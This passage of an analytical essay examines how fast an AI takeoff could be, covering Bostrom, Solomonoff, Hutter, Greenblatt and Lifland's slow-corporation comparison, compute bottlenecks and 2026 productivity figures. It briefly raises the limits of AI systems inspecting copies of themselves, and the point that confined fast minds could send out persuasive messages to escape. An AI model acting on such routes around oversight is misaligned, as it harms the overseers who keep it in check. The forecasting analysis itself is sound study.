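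People have a better chance of correcting a system that works through many short jobs, because each job is an opportunity to catch a problem. But Christiano expected people to rely on other AI systems for much of the inspection, and a copy of the inspected system may share its blind spots.

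## What thinking speed adds to the case for a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Many later writers use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for anything from a few weeks to a year. A government might have time to pass an emergency law during a year-long takeoff, but not during one that lasts an afternoon.

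Bostrom describes the speed of a takeoff with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation effort ÷ resistance to improvement

Optimisation effort is the skilled work that goes into making a system more intelligent. Resistance, which he calls recalcitrance, is how much of that work each improvement takes. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on an AI, and each doubling of its ability takes 500 researcher-years. Its ability then doubles twice a year. If 1,000 minds with k = 50 replace the researchers, the effort rises to 50,000 subjective years per calendar year, and the relation gives 100 doublings a year.

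But if each doubling also needs a two-month training run, there can be at most six a year. The relation has no separate term for waiting, so the wait has to count as resistance. With 50,000 subjective years of effort and six doublings a year, the resistance is about 8,300 researcher-years per doubling, even though the research is no harder than before.

Once the AI does the research, the research effort grows with its ability. If each doubling of ability keeps taking 500 researcher-years, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and mathematically the ability reaches infinity in a finite time. If the work needed for a doubling also doubles each time, the doublings come at regular intervals. If it grows faster than that, they come further and further apart.

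### The speed explosion

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a feedback loop that depends only on thinking speed. Yudkowsky summarized it in a few lines in 1996, and Hutter calls it the most compelling argument for a technological singularity. People had been doubling computing speed about every two years. Once AIs as good as people do that work, each doubling takes two subjective years, but the AIs think twice as fast after each one, so the next takes half as much calendar time.

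| Doubling | k during the work | Calendar time it takes | Total calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days |
| 20th | about 520,000 | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes |

The steps take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, so any number of them takes at most four years. Hutter accepts that physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinity, but he thinks today's computers are so far from those limits that the result would still transform the world.

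The weak step is the one from "two years of work" to "two subjective years of work", because it treats everything that happened in those two years as thinking. Hutter himself notes that machines in real factories still have to make the new computers. Suppose that 18 months of the original two years went on design and six months on making and testing chips, and that only the design speeds up:

calendar time for one doubling = 1.5/k + 0.5 years

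The table compares this with Solomonoff's case, and with a case in which each generation of AI also makes the factories a fifth quicker.

| Doublings | k reached | Everything speeds up with k | Factories always take 6 months | Factory time falls by a fifth each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 years | 5.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 years | 8.0 years | 5.2 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.0 years | 13.0 years | 5.5 years |
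| Any number | no limit | 4 years | no limit | 5.5 years |

If factories still take as long as before to make and test each generation of chips, computing speed ends up doubling every six months. That is four times the old pace and, by Amdahl's law, the most that even infinitely fast designers could achieve. Computing speed would still explode if the factories also got faster by a constant fraction each round, but they would have to keep improving for a long time. After 20 rounds, they would be making and testing each new generation of chips in about two days.

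The loop also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in virtually every field studied, progress takes more research effort as a technology advances. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the total time rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much, the extra thought cancels out the extra speed, and every doubling still takes two years. The number of chip researchers has grown much more slowly than doubling each time chip speed doubles, so the factories look like the bigger obstacle.

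### Faster but no more intelligent

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow explosively, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become far more intelligent than people. He argues that a speed explosion need not cause an intelligence explosion, because a society of software minds could use all its new hardware to add members without making any of them more intelligent. A bigger society might invent more per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

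There may also be a highest possible level of intelligence, as there is a best possible way to play chess. Minds at that level would differ only in speed and information. If people were close to it, they could record a fast society and follow it in slow motion. Hutter doubts that people are that close, but he can't rule it out.

Whether a rise in intelligence looks like an "explosion" can depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we measure its skill as 1/(1 − I) instead, the score is 2 when I is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, 1,000 when it is 0.999, and infinity at perfect play, though the program's moves are the same. Bostrom's relation has the same problem because it needs a unit of intelligence, and there is no natural one. A takeoff forecast is easier to judge if it predicts something concrete,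 such as when an AI will be able to run a research laboratory by itself.

Hutter thinks the main danger to people outside the fast society depends on whether the explosion goes inward or outward. In an inward explosion, the society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and the people watching soon stop understanding it. In an outward explosion, the society turns more and more matter into computers and competes with people for resources. The inward kind may not be as harmless as he suggests, since fast minds that stay in one building can still send out persuasive messages, as Vinge's prisoner did.

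### Three companies

Most of the recent arguments for a fast takeoff rely on improvements in software, which don't require new factories. An AI company can improve its algorithms, the methods it uses to train and run models, without making new chips. If AI systems did all of this research, they could improve the software they run on.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster the research would go. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has one-fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time and one-fifth of its staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and staff. All three have the same total amount of computing.

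| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody better than today's median | as at a leading AI company | all world-class |
| Total labour in researcher-years | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Total computing in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
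| Algorithmic progress (guesses) | a tenth or less | 1 | about 20 |

Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to do badly. They guess that NormalCorp could match its entire output in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp runs 200,000 AI researchers for one calendar year, each fifty times faster than a person. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp but adds more staff, so they think it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do badly but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra speed happens to stop helping research at about human speed.

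Greenblatt and Lifland expect AutomatedCorp to make only about 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp, even though it does 2,500 times as much thinking and each of its researchers has k = 50. This is a much weaker claim than the speed-of-thought assumption.

Progress at 20 times the present pace would still be a dramatic change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two thirds every year, and that language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a person does. Closing that gap would take about ten and a half years at the present pace and about six months at 20 times the pace. A six-month transition would be a fast takeoff in the loose sense but not in Bostrom's.

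### Where the speed figures come from

According to Greenblatt and Lifland, the 200,000 copies and the fiftyfold speed are basically the estimates in *AI 2027* for the first superhuman AI researchers, and Greenblatt got similar numbers himself. The fiftyfold speed includes a factor of three for working round the clock, so hour for hour a copy would be about 17 times as fast as a person. Some of that speed comes from good coordination and from handing easy jobs to quicker, weaker models.

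An earlier stage of the same scenario involves a thirtyfold speedup. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that a company could run, on 5 percent of its computing power, as 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast. The agents don't have to think 30 times as fast, and the tasks don't include deciding what to research. The forecasters chose this threshold and then tried to predict when AI would cross it. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

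Under the assumptions behind the three companies, faster thinking also adds more than extra staff. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that fifty times the staff achieves only about three times as much, because people in large teams get in each other's way. Faster thinking doesn't cause this problem. If computing never ran short, a company with fifty times the staff at fifty times the speed would achieve about 160 times as much as NormalCorp. One with 2,500 times the staff at human speed would do the same amount of thinking but achieve only about ten times as much as NormalCorp. The guess of 20 for AutomatedCorp is far below 160, presumably because its researchers would often have too little computing for their experiments.

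### Whether the two steps are alike

Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp might help less than going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. People need time to get started, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. The best researchers matter most, and SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp mainly improves its average ones. Companies may also have already found a good balance between staff and computing, so that a large cut hurts more than a large increase helps, just as a farmer would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

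They doubt that the last point matters much, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who are fifty times slower than humans and no better at research than an average engineer. These aliens could use the same farming example to argue that reaching human speed would make little difference.

Some readers were unconvinced. One argued that researchers are short of experiments on models near the largest size, and that because the largest models have grown too, the supply of these experiments has not grown ten-million-fold. Ideas that help a small model often fail in a large one, and it is hard to see how anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting only on systems as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The reply was that a company could aim for a smaller model. Using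 a thousandth of the training computing would lose it the equivalent of about four years of algorithmic progress, but it could then run many experiments at nearly the size of the model it was aiming for. The objector accepted that this might work.

Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher, and that nobody today knows how to use so many. A company that had always worked with that ratio would have automated far more of its experiments. It might still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because the argument depends on readers having a reliable intuition about SlowCorp, and they may expect it to fail largely because they imagine it working the way companies do today.

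A third reader could not ignore the time chips take to exchange data. SlowCorp needs about 500 million H100s running at once to use its computing in one week, and a training run with ten times the chips does not finish ten times sooner. The reader expected much more from a company that did the same 200 hours of work in short sessions over fifty years, with 200,000 chips running throughout. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to disregard such effects, but that is hard when the conclusion rests on intuition.

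### When computing is scarce

Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with this formula:

Y = (aK^s + (1 − a)L^s)^(1/s)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is the computing available for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of computing, and s sets how easily labour can replace computing. At s = 1, extra labour can fully make up for missing computing. At s = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean that Jones used for bottlenecks in research. As s becomes more negative, the scarcer input matters more.

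If s is below zero, L^s shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the pace approaches a ceiling of a^(1/s) times K. With a = 1/2 and K = L = 1 at the start, progress can become at most twice as fast when s = −1 and 16 times as fast when s = −1/4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this ceiling as the maximum speed of software progress with fixed computing power. The table shows how the pace approaches the ceiling.

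| Increase in research labour | s = −1 | s = −1/4 | s = 0 | s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 2,500 times | 2.0 | 9.4 | 50 | 650 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour, so a twentyfold speed-up corresponds to an s of about −0.12. Someone who believes s is −1 should expect AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast as NormalCorp, and to gain almost nothing from thinking even faster.

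The ceiling depends on the assumption that labour and computing are in balance now. One critic imagines a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. If Bob sets K = L = 1, with a = 1/2 and s = −1/2, he will conclude that even billions of superintelligences could make progress only four times as fast as he does. Today's companies make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob. Present-day researchers who set K = L = 1 for themselves could be making the same mistake.

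### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu used the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well labour replaces computing. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per researcher, the two can probably replace each other to a large extent. Whitfill and Wu report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − s), so a value above 1 means s is positive.

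When they counted computing directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes s about 0.6 and implies no ceiling. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments that could be run with that computing, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper.

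Neither estimate is strong. The four companies provide only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much for research as for training its models. This weakens the second estimate especially, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, with 90 percent going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was constant.

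When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling because it is below 1. It makes s about −0.12, as in the AutomatedCorp example, and with a = 1/2 the ceiling is more than 300 times the starting pace. In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out endless explosive growth unless ideas become easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of humans could also set off an explosion, which they find implausible. But it doesn't rule out a few years of extremely fast progress.

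Much therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. If a company can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Faster or better thinking could make computing less of a bottleneck if it helped researchers predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

### Feedback that fades and feedback that grows

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But a technology can help to improve itself without causing one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It must have saved Xerox's engineers some time designing the next model,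 but the effect died out almost at once.

AI researchers could also face diminishing returns. The first generation might double the performance of the next, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the performance of the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that past data on software mostly show more than a doubling, and they put the chance of accelerating feedback at roughly even. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also conclude from the evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

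Thinking speed has a small role in this case. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly count total research effort, which they expect to grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends as companies run more copies of AI models on more chips. They allow for diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel, and conservatively estimate that a hundred times the research effort for a year would speed up progress only about thirtyfold. A company could avoid some of that loss by using its chips to run fewer AI researchers faster.

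In their rapid scenario, with the feedback loop, algorithms become eight times as efficient every year for a decade, a billionfold gain. In their moderate scenario, without the loop, efficiency only doubles each year. If the gain in the rapid scenario were spread evenly, progress would be about twice as fast as it is now, but they expect most of the gain could come in a short burst.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

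Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without more people, more training chips or any other growing input from outside. In their model, that happens when the product of these three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows
- the growth in research effort that comes from more capable AI
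- the growth in AI capability that comes from better algorithms

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5 if they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

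To see how close companies are to self-sustaining feedback, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI did not make researchers more productive at the start, since studies at the time had not clearly found a benefit. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point, so the feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

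The average could hide a recent rise. If the last eight points produced the whole gain, a fourfold gain would be about 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The table also includes the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Reported gain in productivity | Gain per point, spread over 16 points | Gain per point, if all of it came in the last 8 |
|---|---|---|
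| 1.4 times | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| 2 times | 4 percent | 9 percent |
| 4 times | 9 percent | 17 percent |

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and even the 9 percent average would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. Their conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable as a best guess, but a plausible change to one input would reverse it.

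Acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others will eventually limit progress, as Amdahl's law implies. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. AI systems might therefore improve faster at programming and mathematics but remain slow to improve at work that is harder to check.

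### The companies' own measurements

The 2026 figures from AI companies are striking. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

| Measure | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with Claude, spring 2026 | Anthropic | 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | up about 8 times |
| How often AI beat human researchers at research decisions | Anthropic | 50 percent for 2025 models, 64 percent in April 2026 |
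| Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding, over six months | OpenAI | up 100 times |

These figures are all self-reported by companies that benefit if investors and customers think their models are powerful, and they measure different things. A model that writes long-winded code will raise the number of lines even if the research goes no faster. OpenAI's figure measures the growth in its use of AI, not the resulting benefit, and since no share can exceed 100 percent, the share must have started at 1 percent or less. Even the fourfold estimate is for people working with AI's help, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. An influential trial in 2025 had found that AI tools made programmers less productive.

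The trend is harder to dismiss than any single figure, because measures with different flaws all rose. But OpenAI's agents, working without help, still fail at most of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks described earlier, which suggests that people still do much of the difficult work. A company could find out more by randomly giving some teams a newer model than others and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues call for such experiments, and for companies to publish how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

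Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought a dramatic speed-up was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. They made these forecasts before the companies published their 2026 figures.

### A fast start and a lasting acceleration

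Self-sustaining progress is not necessarily fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe the total strength of the feedback with a number, here called E. If algorithms become 1 percent better while people and chips stay the same, the amount of improvement per year rises by E percent. The growth rate climbs by itself if E is above 1 and falls if E is below 1. How soon this happens depends on the starting pace.

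The table compares the present pace, at which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, with AutomatedCorp's pace, which is twenty times as fast. It assumes E stays constant.

| E | Starting at the present pace | Starting at 20 times the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | growth rate halves after 9 years | halves after 5.5 months |
| 1 | growth rate stays the same | stays the same |
| 1.1 | growth rate doubles after 4.6 years | doubles after 2.7 months |
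| 1.5 | growth rate doubles after 11 months | doubles after 17 days |

With E = 0.9, the feedback fades, but if progress starts at twenty times the present pace, algorithms still become about a thousand times more efficient in the 5.5 months before the growth rate halves. At the present pace, the same gain would take more than six years. With E = 1.1, the feedback sustains itself, but if progress starts at the present pace, the growth rate takes more than four years to double.

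Thinking speed mainly affects the starting pace of a takeoff. Researchers who think fifty times faster find the next idea sooner, but their speed doesn't make later ideas easier to find. Thinking speed can also strengthen the feedback, as in Solomonoff's loop, if better algorithms let the same chips run each mind faster.

With E = 1.5 and the twentyfold start, the equation reaches infinity after about 33 days. Training a leading model can take longer than that. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that a company with AutomatedCorp's researchers could train something like GPT-4 in a week on a hundred H100s, which would allow many more rounds of improvement in those 33 days. But a takeoff lasting minutes or hours would end before even one such run finished, so it would have to come from changes that need no new training, such as better tools or better ways of using an existing model.
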